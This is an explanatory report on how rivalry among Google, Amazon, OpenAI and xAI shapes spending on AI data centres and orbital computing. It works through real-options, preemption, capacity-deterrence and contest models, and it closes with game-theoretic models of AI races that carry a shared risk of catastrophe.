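# How competition among Google, Amazon, OpenAI and xAI shapes investment in AI, from data centres to orbit

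## The four companies and what they compete for

Google, Amazon, OpenAI and xAI are American companies that develop artificial intelligence, sell it, or sell the computing power that runs it. Since early 2025 all four have committed record sums to data centres, the buildings that house AI chips. Two of them also have an interest in orbital data centres, which are satellites that carry AI chips and run them on solar power. Google put a first test satellite into orbit in October 2026, as Beals announced in *Our Project Suncatcher prototype satellite is in orbit* (2026). SpaceX, the rocket company that has owned xAI since February 2026, plans a far larger system. But Google estimates that orbital clusters could become feasible only around 2035, and only if launch prices fall to roughly $200 per kilogram from $1,500 to $2,900 now, according to The Free Press Journal's *AI Data Centres In Space*.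 It remains to explain how far these companies build because their rivals build, and why any of them would pay for hardware in orbit years before it is cheaper than a building on the ground.

### Compute and its units

Compute is the processing capacity that developers use to train and run AI models. To train a model, a developer feeds it text, code and images and adjusts its internal settings, often hundreds of billions of them, until its predictions improve. Inference is running the finished model each time somebody asks it a question. A developer pays for a training run once, but inference costs grow as more people use the model.

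Most of the money goes into capital expenditure, or capex, which is spending on long-lived assets such as chips, buildings and power equipment. A company pays for these assets at once, but its accounts spread the cost over the years it uses them. It can therefore look very profitable and still run short of cash. In the third quarter of 2026, for example, Amazon reported its highest operating margin ever, but also that more cash had gone out than come in over the preceding year.

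Builders give the size of a large data centre in gigawatts (GW), or billions of watts, because the supply of power usually limits how many chips a site can run. Nvidia, which designs most of the world's AI chips, has a reference design that fits about 40,000 of its Rubin processors into a tenth of a gigawatt, according to Live Trading News' *One Million Satellites, 175 Gigawatts* (2026). At that rate, a gigawatt would run about 400,000. The same article calculates that the world's data centres drew about 55 GW on average in 2025, by dividing the International Energy Agency's figure for their electricity use that year by the number of hours. Live Trading News is a minor source, but the calculation is correct. OpenAI's plans are large by comparison. Nvidia puts the company's current and planned commitments at about 12 GW of Nvidia computing capacity, as Journal du Net reported in *OpenAI lève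 11 milliards de dollars* (2026). The solar arrays on Google's test satellite are rated at around one kilowatt, or a millionth of a gigawatt.

The expectation that more compute will give better models goes back to a pattern that OpenAI researchers published in 2020. A language model learns by predicting the next fragment of text, and the researchers measured its average error, called the loss, on text it had not seen. As they raised training compute over many orders of magnitude, the loss fell along a smooth curve, roughly in proportion to C^−0.05, where C is the compute. Each tenfold increase in compute cut the loss by about 11 per cent. The returns diminish fast, but they are predictable, which helps companies that must order chips and power years ahead. Lower loss has tended to go with better performance on useful tasks, though not in any fixed proportion. Since 2024 developers have also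 found gains at the inference stage, with "reasoning" models that work through a problem at length before they answer.

The curve relates a developer's compute to the quality of its own model, without accounting for its competitors. If all four companies increase their compute tenfold, all four can expect better models, but their ranking may stay the same.

### Google

Google, whose parent company is Alphabet, makes most of its money from advertising. Ads brought in $82 billion of Alphabet's $127.6 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Alphabet Google Ad Revenue Up 10.5%* (2026), and most of that ad revenue came from search. Google Cloud, which rents computing power and software to other companies, brought in $30.7 billion, about double its revenue a year earlier. Google also designs its own AI chips, called Tensor Processing Units (TPUs).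 It runs its own models on them, rents them to cloud customers and now sells complete TPU systems. Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours* (2026) lists these sales among the causes of the cloud unit's growth. Google also buys Nvidia's chips.

Google's models are called Gemini. In July 2026 Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, told analysts that Google had not lost the AI race but conceded that it had ground to make up in coding, according to The Next Web's *Google is not losing the AI race, Pichai tells doubters* (2026). By October he was describing two new models, Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon, as "leading at the frontier", which means the highest capability any model has reached so far. This is a chief executive's description in an earnings statement, but none of the other three companies combines strong models, its own chips, a large cloud and an older business rich enough to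 pay for much of the rest.

### Amazon, and the separate matter of Blue Origin

Amazon is best known as a retailer, but most of its profit comes from its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). Mint's *Amazon's cloud business grows 39%, but $42 billion in cash flows out* (2026) ranks AWS as the world's largest cloud provider. In the third quarter of 2026, AWS supplied 23 per cent of Amazon's revenue and 63 per cent of its operating profit, according to Exame's *Amazon tem margem recorde e AWS acelera, mas lucro decepciona* (2026). Like Google, Amazon designs its own AI chips, called Trainium. In October 2025 it launched Project Rainier, a cluster with 500,000 second-generation Trainium chips, as Finance News Network reported in *Amazon shares jump 12% as cloud and AI spending fuel record results* (2025).

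Amazon's own Nova models are weaker than those of the leading developers, and Amazon compensates by selling AWS customers access to many other companies' models through its Bedrock service. In its third-quarter results, Amazon (2026) listed new Bedrock models from OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, the developer of Claude. Amazon also owns stakes in Anthropic and OpenAI. It can therefore earn money from another company's successful model if the model runs in Amazon's data centres or Amazon owns part of the developer.

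Jeff Bezos, who founded Amazon and chairs its board, owns the rocket company Blue Origin. Amazon and Blue Origin have separate finances and separate plans in space, so a Blue Origin project is not evidence of how Amazon spends its money. Blue Origin is among the companies that have announced orbital data centres, according to Mediasat's *SpaceX Gets Approval to Launch 1 Million Data Center Satellites* (2026). Amazon's satellite business, Amazon Leo (formerly Project Kuiper), provides internet connections. On orbital data centres, Amazon has so far only raised objections. It criticised SpaceX's application to launch a million computing satellites and suggested that SpaceX could need centuries to launch them all, as HeadTopics' *FCC Authorizes SpaceX to Deploy Up to 1 Million Starmind Data Center* (2026) recounts.

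### OpenAI

OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it, which are among the strongest available. Sarah Friar, its chief financial officer, has said that ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users and that half of revenue comes from consumers and half from businesses, according to Journal du Net. Advertising has begun to add to that revenue.

Unlike Google and Amazon, OpenAI has no older business to draw on. It raises money from investors and rents most of its computing capacity from companies that include AWS. Much of that capacity runs on Nvidia chips. Amazon and Nvidia are also investors in OpenAI. In February 2026 Amazon committed $50 billion, and Nvidia and the Japanese investment group SoftBank committed $30 billion each, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). The funding round had grown to $122 billion when it closed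 on 31 March, according to The Rio Times' *OpenAI Reportedly Raises US$11 Billion* (2026).

According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value*, OpenAI set out to raise at least $30 billion in its next round, cut its target when shares in AI companies fell, and had received about $11 billion by 6 November. It has also put off a stock-market listing. How much OpenAI can build depends on what outsiders think of its prospects, and a visible lead over its rivals is one of the few pieces of evidence it can offer them.

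### xAI

Elon Musk founded xAI, the youngest of the four companies, in 2023. It develops the Grok models and has built very large data centres around Memphis, Tennessee, filled with Nvidia chips. SpaceX's takeover of xAI put Grok, the social network X, the Starlink satellite internet service and a rocket fleet under one owner, as Mogensen described in *Elon Musk fuses SpaceX with xAI*.

SpaceX's AI business, which it now reports as "Super Intelligence", had revenue of $7.56 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than half of SpaceX's total and nearly three times the figure of the quarter before, according to Gerut (2026) in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*. This revenue includes X and an unknown amount that two competitors, Anthropic and Google, pay to lease computing capacity from SpaceX, so it does not measure demand for Grok. Google is also a shareholder in SpaceX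 as well as a customer and competitor, and a fall in the value of its shares reduced Alphabet's profit that quarter, according to TheWrap's *YouTube Ad Revenue Jumps 9% in Third Quarter* (2026).

### The prizes

The four companies compete most obviously for revenue from AI products, which is growing quickly. Friar said that OpenAI's business grew by 70 per cent from the second quarter of 2026 to the third.

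Cloud customers matter more to Amazon and Google. Moving software from one cloud to another is troublesome, so a customer won this year may keep paying for a long time. A shortage of capacity is also dangerous because a customer turned away may settle elsewhere. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told investors in the summer of 2026 that even with its enlarged capex plan, the company would not have enough capacity to meet that year's demand, according to Boston 25 News' *Amazon delivers disappointing 3Q results and offers cautious outlook for holiday period*.

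Google also has a search business to protect. A person who asks ChatGPT a question may not type it into a search engine, and the judge in a federal antitrust case over Google's search business concluded in 2025 that AI already posed a growing threat to it, as NDTV Profit noted in *Alphabet Sales Beat Estimates On Google Cloud Unit Growth*. Google has responded by putting AI answers into search, including a separate tab called AI Mode. Philipp Schindler, the chief business officer, acknowledged "lower monetisation" of questions asked in AI Mode, as The Business Times reported in *Big Tech’s US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* (2026). Growth in search revenue slowed from 17 per cent in the second quarter of 2026 to 12 per cent in the third, even though Pichai said that the number of searches was growing faster than at any time in five years. The spending can still make sense,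 because it should be compared with what Google would lose if it held back and some of its search users moved to ChatGPT, not with its old profits from search.

The last thing the companies compete for is an early lead in AI that speeds up AI research. Models now write much of the software at the companies that make them. If a good model helps its developer build the next one sooner, whoever is ahead improves faster than the rest, and a gap of a few months could widen. Under that assumption, coming second costs far more than a few months' sales. The evidence for this effect is thin. The Free Press Journal's *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search* reports Pichai's claim that teams working on Chrome, Ads and Search used Gemini 4 Argon to ship 35 per cent more code with 30 per cent fewer errors. But those are product teams, the figures are Google's own, and shipping more code is not the same as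 making discoveries about AI faster. Even so, a company only has to think the effect plausible for it to influence spending.

### Main events, January 2025 to November 2026

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 21 January 2025 | OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX announce Stargate, a plan to invest up to $500 billion in American data centres over four years | Joint announcement |
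| October 2025 | Amazon launches Project Rainier | Finance News Network |
| November 2025 | Google reveals Project Suncatcher, its research into orbital computing | The Free Press Journal |
| February 2026 | SpaceX acquires xAI | Mogensen |
| 31 March 2026 | OpenAI closes its $122 billion funding round | The Rio Times |
| June 2026 | SpaceX lists its shares on the stock market | Gerut |
| July 2026 | Amazon and Alphabet both raise their capex plans for the year | Boston 25 News; TheWrap |
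| 1 October 2026 | Google announces that its first Suncatcher satellite is in orbit | Beals |
| 29 October 2026 | Alphabet loses nearly $500 billion in market value in a day, after its quarterly results | The Business Times |
| 6 November 2026 | OpenAI receives the first $11 billion of a reduced funding round | Hindustan Times |
| 25 November 2026 | The US Federal Communications Commission authorises SpaceX to launch up to one million computing satellites | HeadTopics |

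### Rivalry or shared demand

When several companies raise their spending at once, each may be building because it fears what will happen if a rival builds and it does not. Alternatively, each may be looking at much the same customers and independently deciding to build.

Competition and demand were both given as reasons for spending in October 2025, when Alphabet and Amazon raised their capex forecasts within days of each other. Alphabet regarded its AI spending as critical for competing with Amazon and Microsoft, according to NDTV Profit. Jassy said Amazon would keep investing aggressively "because we see the demand", according to Finance News Network. Neither statement is strong evidence of the companies' motives. The first is a reporter's summary of Alphabet's thinking, and the second comes from an executive addressing investors, who would rather hear about customer demand than fear of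 rivals.

If Google stopped building data centres tomorrow, Amazon's response would help show whether it builds to meet demand or for fear of falling behind Google. Amazon should build more if it is meeting demand, because Google's customers would need capacity elsewhere, but it could build less if it is only trying to keep up. Nobody can run this experiment, so we have to rely on indirect evidence, such as contracts, internal documents and what companies did when a competitor paused.

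Demand and rivalry are also hard to separate because some of the demand comes from the rivals themselves. OpenAI signed a new agreement with AWS in the third quarter of 2026, and Google leases capacity from SpaceX. If OpenAI rents machines from Amazon to get ahead of Google, the contract appears in Amazon's books as customer demand, even though rivalry prompted it. Higher prices can also increase capex. When Amazon raised its capex plan in July 2026, Jassy gave the higher cost of memory chips as the main reason. More expensive memory raises the capex of every company that buys it, even if none of them has gained a customer or responded to a competitor.

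## Economic models of investing before a rival does

A company cannot easily recover what it spends on a data centre, so economists call the spending irreversible. It can resell the chips, but *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) lists computers among the goods that resell for well below their purchase price even when new, and a building wired for tens of thousands of processors has few other uses. Because of rivals, a company may invest early to take an opportunity before anyone else does, build capacity to discourage a rival from building, or spend to improve its odds of winning a prize that others are also spending to win. Each case has its own model, and the models predict different behaviour.

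### The value of waiting

Business schools teach companies to invest in a project if its net present value (its expected future returns in today's money, minus its cost) is above zero. Pindyck argues that this rule fails when a company can postpone an investment but cannot reverse it, because investing today gives up the chance to learn more first. He and Avinash Dixit later developed the argument in their textbook *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994).

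Suppose that a project costs 100. Next year it will prove to be worth either 200 or 50, with equal probability, and the company discounts next year's money at 10 per cent. Investing now has a net present value of 125/1.1 − 100, or 13.6, so by the business-school rule the company should go ahead. But if it waits a year, it can pay the 100 only if the project proves to be worth 200. It then has an even chance of gaining 100 or nothing, which is worth 50/1.1, or 45.5, today. The difference of 31.8 is the option value, which is what the company gains by being able to learn more before it decides.

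Waiting costs nothing in this example, because the project earns nothing in the meantime. Pindyck's own example is a factory that costs 800 and starts selling at once. It earns 100 this year and then either 150 or 50 every year after that. Investing now is worth 300 and waiting is worth 386, so this company should wait as well. But if the factory cost less than 642, the year of lost sales would outweigh the benefit of first learning what it will earn. A company with customers ready to buy can therefore have good reason to build at once even if it has no rivals. Amazon says that it cannot meet existing demand. If that is right, we can infer little from how fast it builds about whether it fears Google.

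Most projects do not reveal their value on a single date. If the value keeps fluctuating, a company without rivals should invest when

V ≥ β/(β − 1) × I,

where V is the project's value, I is its cost and β is a number above 1 that depends on the interest rate, the expected growth of the market and its volatility. Higher volatility brings β closer to 1 and so raises the multiple. Huisman, Kort and colleagues (2004), in *Strategic Investment under Uncertainty*, used an interest rate of 5 per cent, growth of 1.5 per cent and volatility of 10 per cent a year. With those numbers the multiple is about 1.76, so the company should hold off until the project is worth 176 for every 100 it costs.

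### Preemption

All this assumes that the opportunity will still be there next year. Pindyck wrote that waiting may be impossible when a company expects a competitor to enter a market with room for only one. Investing early to keep a rival from taking an opportunity is called preemption.

In the example with the project that costs 100, let p be the probability that a rival takes the whole market while the company waits. Waiting is then worth only (1 − p) × 45.5, so investing now is better only if p exceeds 0.70. A company that puts the probability at 60 per cent, for example, should still wait.

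The bar drops if the company also has something to lose. Suppose that a rival who gets there first would destroy existing business worth 50, and that investing now would prevent this. The threshold for p becomes

(W − N)/(W + D),

where N is the value of investing now, W the value of waiting when there is no rival, and D the business at risk. With N at 13.6, W at 45.5 and D at 50, the threshold is one third. The formula also works for a project that loses money by itself. If the project cost 120, investing now would be worth −6.4 and waiting 36.4, yet with 50 of existing business at risk the company should invest now if it puts the chance of a rival at about one half or more.

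Of the four companies, Google is closest to this second case because of its search business. OpenAI has no such business to lose, but its investors might leave if it fell behind, and one could count that as part of D. The calculation assumes that investing now removes the danger completely, but Google could build many data centres and still lose searches to ChatGPT. If early investment only halved the chance of losing the old business, the threshold would be 0.45.

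The calculation also treats p as given, although the rival is making the same calculation. *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1985) lets both companies choose, and *On Preemption in Discrete and Continuous Time* (Steg, 2016) restates the model. Two companies can adopt a new technology whose cost falls over time. The first to adopt gains more from it than the second, and its lead lasts until the second adopts too. A company guaranteed to go first would pick the date that best balanced the falling cost against the profits lost by waiting. Without that guarantee, its rival can do better by adopting just before that date, and the company can respond by moving earlier still. The date moves earlier until adoption is so expensive that leading pays no more than following, and one of them adopts at that point. Fudenberg and Tirole called this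 "rent equalization", rent being profit above what a company needs to make the investment worthwhile.

Huisman and colleagues give a version with uncertain demand, taken from Dixit and Pindyck's book, in which each company can pay 100 to enter a new market. By their formulas, a company without rivals would enter when an index of demand reached 8.2. With two companies, the first enters at 6.26 and the second waits until 12.32. At 6.26, entering first and waiting to enter second are each worth about 16, while the same opportunity would be worth about 40 to a company without rivals. The threat of a rival therefore reduces the opportunity's value by more than half, though the first company still expects a profit.

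If demand is already above 6.26 when the game begins, both companies may build at the same time. At an index of 8, entering first is worth 39, entering second 28 and entering together only 14. Neither company can be sure what the other will do, and in equilibrium each invests with a probability of 0.45 at every opportunity until at least one does. More than a quarter of the time they enter together, which neither wanted. At lower demand, entering together can leave both with a loss.

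Rivalry can also make companies wait longer. Weeds (2000), in *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition*, modelled two companies that can each pay K to start research towards the same patent. Once a company has started, it has a constant chance h of success per year, while the patent's value drifts up and down. The first to start has a head start, but its move also pushes the second to start, since the patent could now go at any moment. From then on both are equally likely to win. Each may therefore prefer not to set off the race. A company without a rival would start when the patent was worth

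β/(β − 1) × (r + h − µ)/h × K,

where r is the interest rate and µ the patent's expected growth. Two rivals that hold each other back wait for the same expression with 2h in place of h in the bracket. With interest at 5 per cent, growth at 2 per cent and a 10 per cent yearly chance of success, they wait for a patent worth 77 per cent more than a lone company would require. *Strategic investment under uncertainty*, a survey with almost the same title as the paper by Huisman and colleagues, has a simpler case in which two identical companies both wait, invest together if the market rises and keep waiting if it falls.

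In the base case of *Real Options and Game Theory* (Weeds, 2002), the chance to invest was worth 40 to a single owner but only 12 to two competing owners together, because one would rush in. A stronger first-mover advantage reduced their combined value from 12 to 1. When Weeds instead raised the volatility of the patent's value from 25 to 35 per cent, both companies held back and kept 47 of a possible 51. The considerable uncertainty of AI revenues is therefore an argument for waiting, even among rivals.

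Preemption would best explain investment where companies hurry to secure something that only one of them can have, such as a power connection or a supplier's output for the year. Companies investing for this reason would accept lower expected returns than a company without rivals would. They would also invest faster on news about a competitor, even without any news about customers, and slow down if that competitor withdrew.

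### Capacity as a commitment

Michael Spence argued in 1977 that an established company can also use investment to warn off a rival. If the company holds more capacity than it needs, the rival will expect a flood of output if it enters. The lecture slides *The Role of Investment in Entry-Deterrence* summarise his idea as a credible commitment through an irrevocable investment. Dixit replied in a 1980 paper of the same title that the rival should ask what the company would do once the rival had entered. Another set of lecture notes, *Entry Deterrence and Predation*, describes Spence's equilibrium as not "subgame-perfect", meaning that it rested on a threat the company would not want to carry out.

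Dixit's own model has a cost function of the form

C = f + wx + rk,

where f is a fixed cost, x is output, k is capacity, and w and r are the costs of running and of building one unit. Before a company builds, each extra unit of output costs it w + r. Once it has built, an extra unit costs only w, up to the limit of k. The money for capacity has gone either way, so the company has reason to produce more, and a rival can work this out.

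In a simple example, the price is 100 minus the two companies' total output. Each unit of output needs capacity that costs 30 to build and 10 to run, and a newcomer must also pay a fixed 110 to enter. If neither company has built in advance, each will produce 20 units. The newcomer earns 400 before its fixed cost, so it enters. If the established company has already built capacity for 40 units, it will use all of it even after the newcomer arrives. The newcomer can then earn at most 100 before its fixed cost, by producing 10 units. This does not cover the 110, so it stays out.

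The established company then earns 800 before its own fixed cost. It would have earned 900 with 30 units of capacity if no newcomer had threatened, and 400 if it had shared the market. So it builds a third more capacity than it otherwise would, giving up 100 of profit to avoid losing 500. It uses all of that capacity, because Dixit's reasoning rules out building capacity that would sit idle. That conclusion depends on how companies compete. *Capacity Precommitment as a Barrier to Entry* (Allen, Deneckere and colleagues, 2000) found that if companies compete on price and need time to build, an established company may deter entry with capacity it leaves idle. An empty data hall is therefore not enough to show whether its owner meant to deter rivals.

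The deterrent can easily fail. If the newcomer does not know about the 40 units, it expects the established company to produce 20, and enters. It also enters if the established company can sell its capacity back at cost, because using a unit then costs that company 40 again, so it would cut output after entry. If the newcomer can rent capacity cheaply, without paying the fixed 110, it has no reason to stay out.

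AI data centres meet these conditions only in part. Rivals can see them, and their owners publish their spending. But SpaceX leases capacity to Anthropic and Google, and where such a rental market exists, a company can lease out spare machines instead of using them against its rivals, and a company that needs machines can rent them instead of building. The four companies are also already in the market, so each can at most hope to slow another's expansion. Announcing a data centre deters rivals even less than building one, because companies can abandon plans, even one like Stargate, which OpenAI and its partners made as visible as they could.

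A company can commit to an investment in stages. Ruble (2016), in *The scaling up of capacity in duopoly under uncertainty*, studied a company that first invests enough to secure its position, then builds the rest only if conditions justify it. In one version of the model, the leader keeps adding just enough capacity to keep its rival on the verge of entering the market. The equivalent for a data centre would be to buy the land and the power connection now and the chips later, though someone who saw only the first purchases might mistake them for caution.

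If deterrence were a main motive, we would expect companies to sink money into capacity before customers had signed for it, make sure competitors knew, and avoid clauses that let them cancel. Above all, some competitor should have cut back in response. If every company announces more capacity and none cuts back, it looks as though deterrence either failed or was not a main motive.

### Contests

Companies can spend heavily even when they aren't trying to preempt or deter rivals. In Gordon Tullock's 1980 contest model, a company's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. If it spends x and all the companies together spend X, its chance is x/X and its expected profit is Vx/X − x, where V is the value of the prize. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) uses the same function as the leading example in its model of competing AI developers, although its main subject is a race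 that carries a risk of disaster.

Each company should keep spending until one more unit raises its expected winnings by exactly one unit. That point comes when V(X − x)/X² = 1. If n companies are equal, then X = nx, and each spends

x = (n − 1)V/n².

With four companies and a prize of 1,000, each company spends 187.5, for a total of 750. Each has a one-in-four chance of the prize, worth 250, and so expects a profit of 62.5. Two companies would spend a total of 500, and more than four would bring total spending closer to the value of the prize.

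A second prize changes the result. Suppose it goes to one of the three remaining companies, again with chances proportional to their spending. Each of the four companies then spends 3/16 of the first prize plus 5/48 of the second. Spending falls if the second prize is taken out of the original 1,000, because there is less to gain by coming first, but rises if the second prize is added on top. For example, with a first prize of 1,000 and an additional second prize of 300, each company spends 218.75.

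| How 1,000 is divided among four companies | Each spends | All spend |
|---|---|---|
| All to the winner | 187.5 | 750 |
| To all four, in proportion to spending | 187.5 | 750 |
| 700 to the first, 300 to the second | 162.5 | 650 |
| 500 to the first, 500 to the second | 145.8 | 583 |
| 100 to each company regardless, 600 to the winner | 112.5 | 450 |

The first two rows are the same because a company that is indifferent to risk values a 25 per cent chance of 1,000 as much as a guaranteed 25 per cent share of it. A company spends less when it will get part of the prize no matter how much it spends.

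The model leaves out differences between the companies, which affect how much they spend. If there are only two companies, and the prize is worth 1,000 to one but only 500 to the other, their total spending is 333, compared with 500 if it were worth 1,000 to both. The company with less to gain spends less, so the other can spend less too. In the model, spending also only improves a company's chance of winning, whereas a real data centre earns money from customers even if its owner comes third.

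In a contest, spending should rise and fall with estimates of the prize, and it should rise at all the companies at about the same time, without much change in their ranking. Growing demand would produce much the same pattern. Amazon's reaction if Google stopped building would not cleanly separate the two explanations either. In the contest, each company would spend 222 if three equal companies were left, up from 187.5 with four. But if Amazon built more after Google withdrew, it might be serving Google's old customers, or it might have seen its own chances improve. Total spending would be slightly better evidence, since it falls from 750 to 667 in the contest, while customers who moved from Google to its competitors would still need about as much capacity as before.

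### Rational for each company, excessive for the group

If all four companies in the contest halved their spending, their chances of winning would not change, and each one's expected profit would rise from 62.5 to 156. But if they agreed to do this, each would be tempted to spend more. While the other three spent 93.75 each, one company could raise its own spending to 249, which would bring its chance of winning to 47 per cent and its expected profit to 221. No company gains by cutting back alone. If one halved its spending while the others did not, its expected profit would fall from 62.5 to 49.

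So an executive can believe that the industry is spending too much and still be right to approve the next data centre. Preemption models also have this gap between one company's interest and the companies' joint interest. In Weeds's model, two companies that plan together always make their first investment later than a company racing to be first.

Still, investment that is excessive for the companies is not necessarily excessive for society as a whole. Extra capacity can lower prices and improve products, and the notes on *Entry Deterrence and Predation* mention a gain to consumers that corresponds to the profits companies compete away. Whether that gain covers the cost depends on the case, and Huisman and colleagues report that competition can leave society worse off too.

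Repeated investment, such as building data centres, does not always lead to waste either. *Preemption and Rent Dissipation with Multiple Investments* modelled two companies adding capacity in a growing market and found that, under a broad range of realistic conditions, they did not compete away their rents. When demand was volatile enough, they even invested together at the best date for society. Like nearly all the models here, this one has only two companies. Fudenberg and Tirole showed that their own result about equal rents does not generally extend to more companies, so the precise figures are a poor guide to a market with at least four serious competitors.

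### Short leads and shared prizes

One objection is that these economic models don't fit the AI industry. A company that releases the best AI model may hold first place for only a few months, and several companies earn money from AI at the same time. If no lead lasts and no company takes the whole market, companies would have less reason to rush to invest before their rivals.

The objection has considerable force against preemption. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues showed in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* that under some conditions a tiny head start is enough to make rivals give up, but that this depends on whether the company behind can leapfrog the leader. AI developers have repeatedly overtaken one another. Weeds concluded that a temporary advantage which rivals can quickly copy favours waiting. Huisman and colleagues describe a case in which being second is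 even the better position, because a better technology may be on the way and each company would rather let the other commit to the old one. A company that fills a building with AI chips shortly before the next generation comes out faces the same problem.

The case for preemption is stronger for power, sites and cloud customers than for first place on model benchmarks. Cloud customers may stay after the model that attracted them has lost its lead, and Weeds gives switching costs as a reason for an advantage to persist after the follower arrives. A site with a large power connection stays useful for much longer than any one model.

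In the contest model, companies can spend just as much when leads are short. Suppose that one contest a year for 1,000, on which each company spends 187.5, is replaced by four contests a year for 250 each. Each company then spends 46.9 per contest, or 187.5 over the year. If its data centres last through all four contests, it can buy them once, but it will still spend 187.5 because that purchase gives it a chance at all four prizes. Short leads reduce spending only if they make the year's prizes worth less in total, for instance because customers have stopped moving to whichever model is best that month.

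Whether sharing the market weakens the incentive to invest first depends on how the companies divide it. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, assumes that the company or country that comes second in a race to build AI with superhuman abilities gets approximately nothing, and finds that an agreement to share the prize would weaken the incentive to move first. The present market is much less winner-take-all, but if Google, Amazon, OpenAI and xAI each expect a share of revenue roughly in proportion to their computing capacity, they have as much reason to spend as if one of them were going to win the whole market. Sharing reduces a company's incentive to spend only to the extent that the company profits when a rival wins. Amazon does profit in that case, through its stakes in Anthropic and OpenAI and the computing capacity it rents to them, so on this reasoning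 it has less to fear from coming second than a company that depends on its own models.

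## Models of a race whose danger falls on everyone

In the models discussed so far, a company that invests too early risks only its own money. An AI developer may also risk a disaster that would hurt its rivals and everyone else. In 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a statement, quoted by Tan, that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In some models, a danger of that size slows the race down, but in others it makes no difference or even speeds the race up.

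### Trading safety for speed

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman wrote the best-known early model, *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In it, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has some level of skill and chooses how careful to be, on a scale from 0 to 1. Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus care wins. The probability that its AI is safe equals its level of care. A team receives a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e, or "enmity", measures how much a team minds losing.

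Suppose the teams know each other's skill and the best leads the second by Δ. If the leader takes care s, losing is worth s(1 − e) to the second team. To win, that team would have to cut its own care below s − Δ. It prefers to lose as long as s is no more than Δ/e, so the leader can take that much care and still win. With a lead of 0.2 and e at 1, the leader's level of care is only 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. With e at 0.4 the chance is 50 per cent, and with e at 0.2 it is zero.

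With more teams, the gap in skill between the top two is usually smaller. If skills fall at random between 0 and 1 and e is 1, the average chance of disaster is 67 per cent with two teams and 83 per cent with five. If no team knows anyone's skill, including its own, the figures are 50 and 80 per cent. So in this model, information about skill makes the race more dangerous. But each team chooses its level of care only once. As Fudenberg and Koh point out in *Racing to Ruin*, a static game like this cannot show what happens when rivals watch each other and respond.

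### Why a shared loss may not deter

Tan models the decision to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any mental work a human can. There are two players, and deployment costs I. With probability π the AGI is safe and worth V, of which the second player gets a share S. Otherwise both players lose D, whichever of them deployed it. The leader therefore expects

L = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I,

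and the follower expects

F = SπV − (1 − π)D.

Subtracting one from the other gives

L − F = (1 − 2S)πV − I.

The expected loss from disaster, (1 − π)D, cancels out of the comparison, so going first beats going second when V exceeds I/((1 − 2S)π), however bad the disaster would be.

Suppose deployment costs 10, the AGI is 80 per cent likely to be safe, a disaster would cost each player 200, and the winner takes the whole prize, V. Going first is better than going second if V is above 12.5, but its expected value is positive only if V is above 62.5. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". At a V of 40, for example, the leader expects to lose 18 and the follower 40. If the disaster would cost each player 2,000, the leader would need a V of 512.5 to break even, but going first would still be better than going second at any V above 12.5.

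These thresholds also separate the effect of competition from the effect of harm to others. A single developer that counted only its own losses would wait for a threshold of 62.5, and a planner who counted both players' losses would wait for 112.5. Competition accounts for the drop from 62.5 to 12.5. Impatience does not contribute to the drop, because the model compares payoffs at a single moment.

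The cancellation assumes that the rival will deploy if the player does not. If neither deployed, each would get zero, which is better than losing 18 or 40. Tan takes the rival's acceleration as given because the race is already under way. By contrast, in a RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) that Tan discusses, the players choose beforehand whether to cooperate on safe development. Mutual restraint is then stable if the harm from AGI going wrong exceeds the advantage of being first.

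The cost I does not cancel, because only the leader pays it. A company that builds a data centre and cannot fill it bears the loss alone. So Tan's argument could explain why companies disregard a danger to everyone, but not why they would disregard the risk of losing money on data centres.

### Sharing the prize

With a shared prize, the two players in Tan's model wait until the planner's threshold if the follower's share is at least

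S* = (1 − π)D / (I + 2(1 − π)D).

In the example this is 44 per cent, rising to 49 per cent if the disaster would cost 2,000. Smaller shares help less. If the follower gets 30 per cent, going first beats going second once V reaches 31, but it still loses money on average when V is below 89.

As in the contest model, this works only if the follower receives its share whatever it does, not in proportion to its computing capacity. Tan has in mind a "windfall clause", an agreement made in advance to redistribute the profits from AGI. However, with an equal split, each player would rather let the other pay for deployment, even if the AGI were perfectly safe. Tan accepts the resulting delay because the lost profits, unlike the losses from a catastrophe, can be recovered.

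Tan's other remedy is a penalty that only the leader pays. A developer would deposit money before deployment and lose it if they deployed without independent safety certification. The penalty would have to be twice D, or 400 in the example, to reach the planner's threshold. Tan concedes that nobody could deposit twice the cost of a global catastrophe, but a smaller penalty of 100 would still raise the point at which going first beats going second from 12.5 to 37.5.

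### When two companies can keep to a slower pace

Tan's players make one irreversible move, whereas the two companies in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) can adjust their development speed at any time, from a pause to full speed. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, a fraction of the companies' top speed. If the more advanced company gets ahead of safety research, both face a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Each company's development raises its own profits at a rate α times its speed and lowers its rival's at a smaller rate β.

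The companies can race at full speed or pace themselves, which means advancing only as fast as safety does. If both race instead of pacing, profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). When the hazard from racing (the rate at which disaster arrives) is lower than this, even two companies that trusted each other completely would earn more by racing. A company that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up more growth, (1 − g)α. If the hazard is above this, racing forever is not an equilibrium, because a company would gain by slowing for a while even if its rival kept racing. When the hazard is between the two figures, racing and pacing are both equilibria.

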